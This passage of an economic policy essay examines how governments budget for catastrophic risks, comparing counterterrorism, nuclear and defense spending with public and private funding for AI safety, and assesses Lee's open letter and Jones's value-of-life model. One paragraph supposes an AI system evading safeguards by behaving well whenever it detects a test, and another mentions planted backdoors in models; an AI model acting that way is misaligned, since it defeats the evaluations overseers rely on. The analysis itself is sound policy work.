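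That is a reason to estimate probabilities differently, and the committee did not suggest ignoring them. DHS had sometimes come close to ignoring them. According to a congressional study that Mueller and Stewart describe, the department often scored a target from 0 to 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and from 0 to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two. A dam that no terrorist would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. The likelihood of an attack matters even when it is very uncertain, but the National Research Council reports that, for some grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on guesses.

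The committee also criticized false precision. In one demonstration with made-up data for Chicago, officials calculated that new protections had reduced vulnerability by 31.06 percent. An error of 20 percent in the underlying scores would have been enough to reverse the result. The committee warned against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, because the kinds of harm and the degrees of uncertainty differ too much. Its warning applies to any ranking of dollars per life saved across dangers, including those for missile shields and asteroids. The committee was more hopeful about using one model to compare different ways of spending on the same problem.

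In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues that foreign policy analysts can estimate probabilities usefully even when they are very unsure. He draws on a large collection of geopolitical forecasts, which became less accurate when he rounded them into a few broad categories like those that intelligence reports express in words. However, most of the forecasts were about events within the next year or so, so they are weaker evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened.

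Finally, officials have more to fear from a missed attack than from wasted money. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observes that a politician who favors more security "can never be proven wrong". The measures seem to have worked if no attack comes, and seem to have been too few if one does. A politician who cut the budget would get the blame for any later attack. Publishing a probability adds to the political risk, since an official who called an attack unlikely would look foolish if one happened.

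Officials may overestimate this danger to their careers. President Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a 1983 bombing killed 241 of them, and voters re-elected him in 1984. Britain, Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on homeland security as the United States does, in proportion to their size, and Mueller and Stewart see no sign that their politicians have suffered for it. Fear of blame may explain why a government acts after an attack, but not why the United States spent $75 billion rather than $30 billion.

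### The one percent doctrine and probability neglect

The most famous statement of worst-case thinking comes from a briefing about two months after September 11. American officials had learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met members of al-Qaeda. Vice President Dick Cheney responded that the government had to treat even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon "as a certainty, in terms of our response", according to a passage the journalist Ron Suskind read from his book in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* recounts that Cheney added that the question was not about analysis or the weight of the evidence.

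Taken literally, this rule exaggerates a 1 percent danger by a factor of 100. If a nuclear explosion in New York would cost $5 trillion, a 1 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $50 billion, and a government could reasonably spend up to that much to eliminate the risk. Treating the explosion as certain would justify spending up to $5 trillion. ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes that even a chance below 1 percent can sometimes justify action. An ordinary calculation of expected loss would have justified a very expensive investigation, so Cheney did not need his rule to take the scientists seriously.

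Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration plainly did not react to every 1 percent threat as if it were certain. No government could, because there are too many such threats. The administration must have used something other than the doctrine to decide which threats to fund, so the doctrine is poor evidence of how it set its budgets.

Psychology may be part of the answer. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad it would be and forget how unlikely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) reports two experiments that support this. In one, participants who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water were willing to pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times larger. In the other, people wanted about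 the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one.

These results make it hard to infer the value of a life from spending. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death seems to value a life at $10 million. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1 million risk, the implied value is $100 million. A legislature that ignored probability in the same way would appear to value lives most where the danger is least likely.

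Fear makes people spend too much on dangers they can easily picture, but Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, regards ignoring a danger completely as an equally common mistake. People are much more likely to protect themselves when reminded of a case in which things went wrong. A disaster with no precedent lacks such cases, so its budget may be too small for the same reason that the counterterrorism budget became too large.

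### The case for planning for the worst

A better argument for worst-case planning than Cheney's starts from deep uncertainty, in which experts have no agreed way to estimate a probability. If one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which depends almost entirely on the first expert's estimate. A planner might reasonably distrust that average. The size of the disaster is often easier to estimate, so the planner could choose a program that would keep the damage tolerable if the disaster happened.

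The argument for budgeting for the worst case is stronger when the loss would be irreversible. Governments usually wait for evidence, adjust the budget and try again, as when they build a higher levee after a flood. That approach would fail in a war that destroyed the country, because no government would be left to apply the lesson. It may therefore be worth spending something extra now to keep the chance to correct mistakes later.

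These arguments justify caution, but they do not show how to choose between two worst cases. *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* makes this objection to Cheney's rule, using the example of strangelets, hypothetical particles that some people feared could destroy the Earth. A rule that ignores probability would rank strangelets above nuclear terrorism because they would kill more people. A planner who sets strangelets aside as too unlikely is no longer ignoring probability.

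The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote at length, adds that worst-case thinking can support either side of a decision. A new nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity and fall into chaos. A planner who looked only at the threat from Iraq would have missed the worst case of invading it.

The rule also sets no limit on spending, because the worst case remains possible however much is spent. A break-even calculation can provide a limit even under deep uncertainty. For example, a program that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a $5 trillion disaster breaks even if the annual chance of the disaster is 1 in 2,500. If the most cautious credible expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the most optimistic at 1 in 2,000, the program is worth buying whoever is right. If every expert puts it below 1 in 10,000,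 the program is too expensive. Expert estimates often fall on both sides of the break-even point. The calculation can't then settle whether to buy the program, but it can still be used to identify which disagreement is worth trying to resolve.

### Accidents and adversaries

Nuclear power carries risks from both accidents and deliberate acts. According to the National Research Council, Norman Rasmussen, who led a major American study of reactor accidents in the 1970s, warned that the study treated failures as basically random, an assumption that was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts such as stealing nuclear material. An engineer's estimate of how often a valve sticks doesn't account for a thief who chooses the moment when the valve, the guard and the alarm are all out of order.

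Advanced AI poses a similar mixture of risks. A system might cause a disaster because its developers misunderstood how it would behave, or because someone used it to design a weapon. The argument about adaptable enemies applies to deliberate misuse. If one company's system refuses to help with a weapon, the person who wants it can try another company's, much as a terrorist can move to an unguarded stadium. The argument applies to accidents only if the AI system works around the safeguards, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test. The developers would then face something like an adversary, and good test results would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

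A security agency has less excuse for leaving out probabilities when it plans for ordinary accidents. In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, though most of its budget was not based on a stated probability of war. Engineers could estimate the chance of a detonation by testing switches and explosives separately and combining the results. AI developers do not yet have a comparable way to estimate the chance that a system will cause a catastrophe, so deep uncertainty is a better reason for caution about AI accidents than it was about nuclear ones.

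The legal exemption would cover a military program to defend against AI attacks, but a civilian agency that wrote safety rules for AI companies would normally have to weigh the rules' costs and benefits under the 1993 order. Neither would have to justify its budget that way.

Fear of blame may affect spending on AI risks differently. After September 11, officials could imagine the hearings that would follow a second attack. No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, and it is less clear which official would have to answer for one. Officials who expect little blame for failing to prevent a disaster have little reason to overspend on prevention, and they may well spend too little.

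## What governments spend on AI safety

Few governments publish what they spend on AI safety, meaning work to test, understand and reduce severe risks from AI systems rather than to build or use them. The clearest American figure is the $10 million a year for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests new models. That is about 3 cents per American. In 1951 Congress was reluctant to pay for civil defense but still granted $2.60 per person in today's prices, almost 90 times as much.

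### The American center

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and has changed its name twice since. Federal Budget IQ quotes the spending agreement for fiscal year 2026 as setting aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have complied while giving the center less. It seems to have given slightly more, since *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's current funding at $11 million.

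The administration requested $28 million for 2027, about two and a half times the center's current budget. Some of the increase would pay for testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers. But under the request, the center would also have to speed up AI innovation, promote American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. If only half the money went to safety work, that would be $14 million, not much more than the center has now.

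The increase is also part of a plan to shrink NIST. The administration wants to cut the agency's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million. Because the center would get an extra $17 million, the other laboratory programs would lose about $132 million.

The president's budget request is a poor predictor of how much Congress will provide. For 2026 he requested $830 million for NIST and Congress provided $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*. Gates and Szakal's figures show that $663 million of this was for projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them outside the agency. Those projects received 66 times as much as the AI center.

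For 2027, the House bill provides $725 million for NIST's laboratories, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats say is $119 million less than the year before. The Senate's draft provides $1.1 billion for the whole agency, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither total shows how much the center would get. The full $28 million would be less than 3 percent of the Senate's figure, so Congress could grant or refuse it without noticeably changing the total.

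Congress usually creates a program and suggests its funding in an authorization, then provides the money in a separate appropriation. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. That is $8 million less than the administration had requested for the first year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but put off the decision.

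The committee did expand the center's duties, voting by voice to have it assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, according to the record of the House Science Committee Republicans. Obernolte proposed lifting a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported.

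Congress had not appropriated any of this by early December. A stopgap law funded the government until December 11, and *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on December 7 that there was still no deal. Senate leaders wanted to fund the government into early 2027 in a large package that might also include the annual defense policy bill and a farm bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. If neither passed, agencies would face their third funding lapse of 2026.

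According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell 2026), the most likely outcome was another stopgap at existing levels. The White House had suggested an extension to March 31, and some Democrats preferred February. An extension to the end of March would hold the center at its old budget for the first half of the fiscal year, which began on October 1. By then it would have spent about $5.5 million. If Congress then granted the full $28 million for the year, the center would have six months to spend the remaining $22.5 million, about four times its earlier pace. It would struggle to do that well because its hiring is limited.

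### Britain and other governments

Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI Security Institute as the United States spends on its center, and about 40 times as much per person. Britain's science department planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). ABC News reported the eight-to-one ratio in November 2026. That ratio is consistent with the planned £60 million, so the budget had probably not changed much since the plan was published.

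The British institute's budget is nevertheless falling, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2029/30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, that is a cut of about 16 percent in real terms. DSIT says the money is meant to maintain current operations, and makes no allowance for inflation. It also warns that its figures are only a guide and that it may move money between programs. The institute's £240 million over four years is about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget for the same period. In 2026/27, Britain's weather service gets more than five times as much as the institute, and its space agency gets 11 times as much.

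A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds speculative research in many fields. Its total budget is due to grow from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. Only a little of that is for AI safety, mainly through Safeguarded AI, a program launched in 2024 with £59 million to look for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave as intended. If ARIA spent that £59 million evenly over four years, it would add about £15 million a year, equal to about a quarter of the institute's budget.

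Figures for other governments are older and harder to compare:

- Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is about US$7 million a year. Canada has about an eighth as many people as the United States, so this is roughly six times as much per person.
- The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law and also promotes the European AI industry, so its total budget would overstate its spending on safety. One item that clearly counts is a tender from 2025, worth about €9 million, for outside help in assessing severe risks from general-purpose models.
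- Japan set up its institute in 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Several ministries take part in its work, and a single budget line would miss whatever they contribute in staff.

Adding such budgets together can count the same money twice. In July 2025 the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a research fund that started with £15 million. Canada's institute and ARIA contributed, as did several companies and some charities. Adding the fund to its contributors' budgets would overstate the total.

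### Money inside defense and science budgets

The American center's budget does not include AI safety work in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the universities. The best-known funder of this work is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky long-term research and had a budget of a little over $4 billion in 2024. Its program on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception developed defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. A later program, AI Quantified, funds research on mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work or fail.

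These are small parts of DARPA's budget, but that budget is far larger than the center's. If DARPA spent 1 percent of it on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what its makers intend, that would be about $40 million, or four times the budget of the center, the office people usually cite. At 5 percent it would be $200 million. Misclassifying a few percent of DARPA's spending would therefore create an error larger than the center's entire budget.

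Spending on military AI testing is even harder to count. The Senate's 2027 defense bill provides $203 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. If a thousandth of that paid for checking whether military AI is safe, it would be 20 times the center's budget. The bill also adds $3 billion for a Pentagon group that works on drones and autonomous systems. Some of that will presumably pay for making sure the drones attack the right targets, though the engineers who do this work may not call it AI safety. Its cost may be counted as part of the cost of the drones, just as the cost of a nuclear warhead includes its safety switches.

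Whether such work belongs in the total depends on what researchers learn from it. Testing whether a drone can tell a tank from a bus reduces a real danger but does little to prevent a catastrophe from a general-purpose model. A method for finding hidden behavior in a neural network could help with both. The intelligence agencies' research arm has funded work of this second kind through TrojAI, a program it began in 2019 to detect "Trojans", flaws that an attacker plants in a model during training and can trigger later. The agencies keep most of their budgets secret, so outsiders can't tell how much they spend on such work now.

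The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, started a $20 million AI safety grant program on safe learning systems in 2023, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. Future grants like these depend heavily on whether the Senate or the House prevails in setting the foundation's budget. According to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026), the Senate's bill provides $8.8 billion for the foundation, a modest increase, while the House committee backed a 20 percent cut. A cut of that size might reduce AI safety research even if no legislator voted on that research specifically.

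### How the total changes with the definition

The table starts with the center and adds other federal spending one step at a time. The DARPA share is illustrative.

| What counts as AI safety | Running total | Multiple of the center |
|---|---|---|
| The center alone | $10 million | 1 |
| All of NIST's AI research | $55 million | 5.5 |
| Also 1% of DARPA's budget | about $95 million | 9.5 |
| Also 5% of DARPA's budget instead of 1% | about $255 million | 26 |
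| Also the whole agency that enforces export controls | about $670 million | 67 |

The second row already includes work that many people would leave out. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describes the $55 million as money for AI "research and measurement science". That would cover measuring how accurately a model reads medical scans, which has little to do with severe risk. But much of what the center needs to do its job is better measurement methods, so leaving out the other $45 million entirely would be too strict.

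The last row is only loosely AI safety spending. The Senate's bill provides $414 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced technology, including the chips used to train AI. People who think that keeping these chips from China reduces the risk of a catastrophe might count some of the money as safety spending, though the bureau also controls exports of many goods unrelated to AI. People who think export controls mainly speed up a dangerous race would count none of it.

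The total should exclude spending on AI for science, though some of it sounds like safety spending. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists projects in which more than 15 federal agencies will use AI for research. A few address catastrophic threats. One would search medical and environmental data for signs of a biological attack, and another would trace nuclear material to its source. These projects could well save lives, but they use AI against dangers that exist without it and don't test whether the AI is safe. Another Genesis project would speed up the design of components for nuclear weapons.

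The United States spends $10 million on AI safety under the narrow definition, and might spend $250 million under a generous one that leaves out export controls. The narrow figure is probably cited so widely because it is the only one that appears in a budget document. It is a good measure of the government's capacity to test new commercial models, but not of its overall effort to make AI safe.

### Charities and companies

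Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest private funder of AI safety, estimated that charitable funding for the field came to a little over $100 million in 2024. That is ten times the US center's budget and somewhat more than the British institute's. Open Philanthropy was trying to persuade others to give, and its estimate depends on which donors and projects it knew about. The estimate is also two years old, and the field has changed quickly.

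Large pledges make later estimates harder. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI said it would commit $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience, but it did not divide the sum between them or set a timetable. If a tenth of it went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, more than twice the 2024 estimate for all donors. The effect on AI safety could be slight if the foundation spent most of the money on curing diseases.

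AI companies probably spend more on AI safety than governments and charities combined, but they don't publish figures that outsiders can check. Their safety spending is largely a joint cost, because training a model to refuse to help with weapons, or to follow instructions reliably, also makes it a product that more businesses are willing to buy. Under the incremental method, safety spending would include only work that the company would drop if it cared only about sales, while under the stand-alone method it might include most of the training that follows a model's initial development.

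If the leading developers together employed 500 people on safety, at $1 million each for pay and computing, they would spend $500 million a year, or 50 times the center's budget. Both inputs are guesses, and the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Spending on computing is particularly hard to estimate because companies can move computing power between teams from week to week. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share.

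### The budgets compared

The next table compares other public budgets with the center's 2026 funding and with the administration's 2027 request. The comparison with the request is fairer to the government when the other budget is also a 2027 request.

| Budget | Amount | Multiple of $10 million | Multiple of $28 million | Countries compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | about $80 million | 8 | 3 | UK with US |
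| Nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction, 2027 request | $2.6 billion | 260 | 93 | US only |
| DARPA, 2024 | about $4 billion | 400 | 140 | US only |
| AI for science (Genesis Mission), period not stated | over $5 billion | 500 | 180 | US only |
| Golden Dome, 2027 request | $17.9 billion | 1,790 | 640 | US only |
| All missile defense, 2027 request | $85.8 billion | 8,580 | 3,060 | US only |
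| Defense, 2027 Senate bill | nearly $1.1 trillion | 110,000 | 39,000 | US only |
| National defense, 2027 request | $1.54 trillion | 154,000 | 55,000 | US only |

The two defense totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The Senate's bill funds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies through ordinary appropriations. It leaves out the Energy Department's work on nuclear warheads, which the request for national defense includes. The administration also wanted Congress to provide a large part of its total through reconciliation, and the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of that amount into its own bill.

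Both totals cover far too much to measure spending against a single risk, whether nuclear attack or AI. The Senate's bill includes $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, about 20,000 times the center's budget.

Nonproliferation is the most useful of the security comparisons because those programs also aim to remove a particular danger at its source. If the government spends $250 million a year on AI safety, a tenth of what it spends on nonproliferation, then most of the 260-fold gap comes from a narrow definition of AI safety spending. The $656 million for securing and removing nuclear and radioactive material is alone 66 times the center's $10 million and 23 times the requested $28 million.

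The comparison with AI for science is useful because it covers the same technology and the same government. However, the White House gave a total of more than $5 billion without saying how many years it covers. That total is 500 times the center's budget if agencies spend it in one year, or 100 times if they spread it over five. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, at a time when total federal research funding is due to fall. The administration has therefore mostly chosen to move existing research money toward using AI, and it could have moved some toward testing AI in the same way.

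Many published comparisons of AI safety and military spending use a worldwide figure for one and a single country's figure for the other. A ratio that uses worldwide figures for both can only be rough. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military spending by all governments at about $2.7 trillion in 2024. The American, British and Canadian institutes together cost just under $100 million a year. If every other public body brought the total to $200 million, governments would spend about 13,500 times as much on their armed forces as on AI safety. For Britain alone, with a defense budget of just over £60 billion, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. The American ratio of 154,000 to 1 is far from typical, partly because the United States has such a large military and partly because its center is so small.

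These ratios compare spending without measuring its benefits. A budget of $10 million is very easy to justify by the break-even test, because at $13 million per life, the center covers its cost if it prevents one expected death a year. If an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million Americans, the center would have to lower the catastrophe's annual probability by only 1 in 13 million, or by about 1 in 4.6 million with a budget of $28 million. Nobody has measured whether the center lowers the probability by that much.

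## Whether defense spending is a better yardstick than the value of a statistical life

Lee argues in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, that a government spending 8,000 times less on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) than on its military must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. If it does not believe this, Lee argues, it should spend far more on alignment. The main alternative to using military spending as a benchmark is to value the people at risk at the value of a statistical life (VSL) and ask what protecting them is worth.

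### Where the 8,000 comes from

The letter divides $800 billion, roughly the US military budget in 2024, by $0.1 billion, the low end of an estimate of global AI safety funding. It therefore compares one country's military spending with the whole world's safety spending. The gap is larger when both figures are for the US government. Lee's references give $820 billion for the military and $10 million for the government's AI safety institute, a ratio of 82,000 to 1.

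Lee then assumes that the dangers a military guards against are equivalent to an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. An AI risk 8,000 times smaller would be 0.001 percent. The letter says that a policymaker who believes the risk is that small must be 99.95 percent certain of never adopting the view of most experts, who put it at 2 percent or more. It reasons that today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one might hold after further study, so a 0.05 percent chance of ending up at 2 percent alone would make today's estimate 0.001 percent.

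That step is valid, but the letter gives no source for the 8 percent. It is also unclear whether the figure is the risk that remains with the US military in place or the risk the country would face without it. An army that has made invasion almost impossible may be well worth its cost even though the remaining risk is tiny. Estimates of AI risk, by contrast, describe a danger that governments have so far done little to reduce.

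Lee hopes the letter will persuade politicians who oppose a pause in AI development. Such a politician might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 1 percent, but that is 1,000 times the probability that the letter says would justify current spending.

### Whether military budgets reflect beliefs

The argument requires the military budget to show how much a government would pay to avoid a catastrophe. But that money, like spending on the nuclear arsenal, serves many purposes, and nobody can say how much of it is for preventing the worst wars. One critic replied to Lee online that nobody in a democracy has to believe that military spending is 8,000 times as useful; it only has to be much easier to agree on, which depends heavily on what earlier governments did. Military spending also rewards politicians' constituents. Lee conceded that the letter would probably not convince politicians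 with such motives.

The letter itself gives a reason to doubt that budgets reflect beliefs. It says that fear of foreign invasion has declined over the past century and fear of advanced AI has grown over the past decade, while budgets have stayed much the same. If that is right, the military budget is poor evidence of what people now believe about war.

Even a budget that reflects beliefs might be a bad benchmark. Mueller and Stewart found that the extra American spending on counterterrorism after 2001 cost far more than it was worth, and using it as a precedent would have repeated the mistake with other dangers. A legislator could also accept every number in the letter and restore consistency by cutting the military budget.

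### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Lee's figures for AI risk come mainly from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar reports medians of 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. The lower figure in the letter's range of 5 to 12 percent for AI experts comes from a separate survey and refers to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

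The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates for the same death toll. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
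| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (0.08% by 2030) |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (1% by 2030) |
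| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% |
| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | at least 10% |

The extinction figures for 2022 are from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The last two rows give the opinions of individual researchers, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

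Headlines about "catastrophe" can refer to much smaller events than the word suggests. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that caused that much damage and killed nobody would qualify.

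Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a number like 10 percent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. There are good reasons to be suspicious of such numbers. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people had to give a percentage, and 750,000 times lower when they had to give a chance of 1 in some number. That casts doubt on the letter's figure for the general public, which is also 5 percent. The experts may also not be typical of their field. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

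The letter's argument can hold even if much of this doubt is justified. Superforecasters were the most skeptical group the letter cites, and their estimate is still about 2,000 times the 0.001 percent that it says current spending implies. They also rated a nuclear catastrophe only about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The claim that AI risk is comparable in size to the worst military risks is the best supported part of Lee's argument.

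### What the next dollar would buy

Two equally large dangers warrant equal budgets only if spending is equally effective against both. Lee assumes in a footnote that it roughly is. The assumption rules out, for example, a case in which 10 percent more military spending lowers military risk by 10 percent while 10 percent more AI safety spending lowers AI risk by only 0.1 percent.

If money works equally well against both risks, budgets should be proportional to the risks. With Lee's 8 percent for military risk and the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for AI, the United States should spend 27 percent as much on AI safety as on its military, or about $213 billion a year. In the case Lee rules out, the figure falls to $2.1 billion, which is still 21 times the letter's estimate of worldwide spending.

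Several commenters on the letter thought even this was too optimistic. One wrote that armies know how to use money, by getting more of what they have and developing better versions of it, but that it is unclear how anyone would "buy AI safety".

Lee answered with a hypothetical in which a country with a large military learns that its enemies have drone swarms that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Some of its experts think the country is doomed, some propose lasers, and others point out that the enemy could attack in bad weather, when lasers would not reach the drones. Every defense the country tests fails. Lee thinks it should keep spending a similar amount and explore all the possibilities, since nobody would advise it to cut its military budget a hundredfold.

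The critic replied that money cannot conjure up a solution and that only concrete plans turn into a budget. Lee accepted that plans would be needed at some point and suggested several:

- better protection of AI companies' networks against hackers
- promising but expensive alignment methods
- grants for university research and public education about AI risk
- a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if a government had to shut AI down suddenly

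The drone example is a good argument against spending almost nothing until a solution appears. It is a weaker argument for a budget on a military scale, because a large military can move its existing laboratories and thousands of engineers to a new problem, while AI safety is a small field that would first have to train people. Of Lee's suggestions, only the reserve could quickly absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would reduce the risk only if a government were willing to order a shutdown.

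Lee also argues that uncertainty favors spending. If there is a 50 percent chance that money works as well against AI risk as against military risk, and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing, then on average it works half as well. This is correct as long as the money can't make things worse.

Another critic thought the outcome could be worse than that, because the most obvious effect of spending money on AI is to speed it up. Lee replied that companies already spend $200 billion to $600 billion or more on making AI more capable, while safety gets $100 million to $200 million. An extra $1 billion for each would raise safety funding by five to ten times its current level and capabilities funding by less than 1 percent. This reply holds if safety depends on the ratio between the two sums. But safety research sometimes makes AI systems more useful, and one such discovery could speed up development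 out of proportion to its cost.

### Jones's rule for the right amount

Jones starts from the VSL instead. In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of human extinction. The person should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar of it would do no more good than a dollar of consumption. At that point:

Safety spending / consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life

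Responsiveness, which economists call an elasticity, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption per person, that is about 180 years. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for responsiveness and 1 percent for the risk:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Each American should therefore spend about $1,000 a year, or $340 billion for the country. (Jones applies the percentage to GDP, which gives a larger sum.) Raising spending by 1 percent from $1,000 costs each person $10. It lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in a million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10.

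A responsiveness of 0.01 means that 10 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.1 percent. Lee rules out exactly this case as too pessimistic. The two approaches are in fact closely related. If one writes Jones's condition for military risk as well and divides one by the other, the value of life drops out:

AI budget / military budget = (AI responsiveness × AI risk) / (military responsiveness × military risk)

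This is Lee's rule without the assumption of equal responsiveness. Comparing AI with defense thus avoids putting a price on life, but only by assuming that Congress has already chosen the right military budget.

### A problem with Jones's larger figures

The calculation above balances costs and benefits only if the spending lasts one year. In Jones's full model, people spend for ten years before the risk arrives. An extra $10 a year then costs $100 in total but still buys a benefit of $10, so the right amount falls to about $100 per person a year, or $34 billion for the country.

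The full model gives much higher figures. In its main case, the extinction risk is 1 percent, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table compares the cost of this and four variations with the value of the lives saved, using his figures of $85,000 for GDP per person and $10 million per life.

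| Assumptions | Best share of GDP per year | Fall in extinction risk | Value per person | Ten-year cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.33 points | $33,000 | $134,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.11 points | $11,000 | $71,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 points | $80,000 | $197,000 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.07 points | $7,000 | $50,000 |
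| Each dollar removes more risk | 12.5% | 0.43 points | $43,000 | $106,000 |

In every row the program costs more than twice what it is worth. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units, in which the model sets the value of a life at 180 years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. These shares are probably much too high as well, because the simulations use the same units.

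These numbers are from a March 2025 draft, but Jones kept the 1 percent conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter. Gilson (2026) reports that in January 2026 he still recommended spending at least that share of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones said he could not give an exact number but the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

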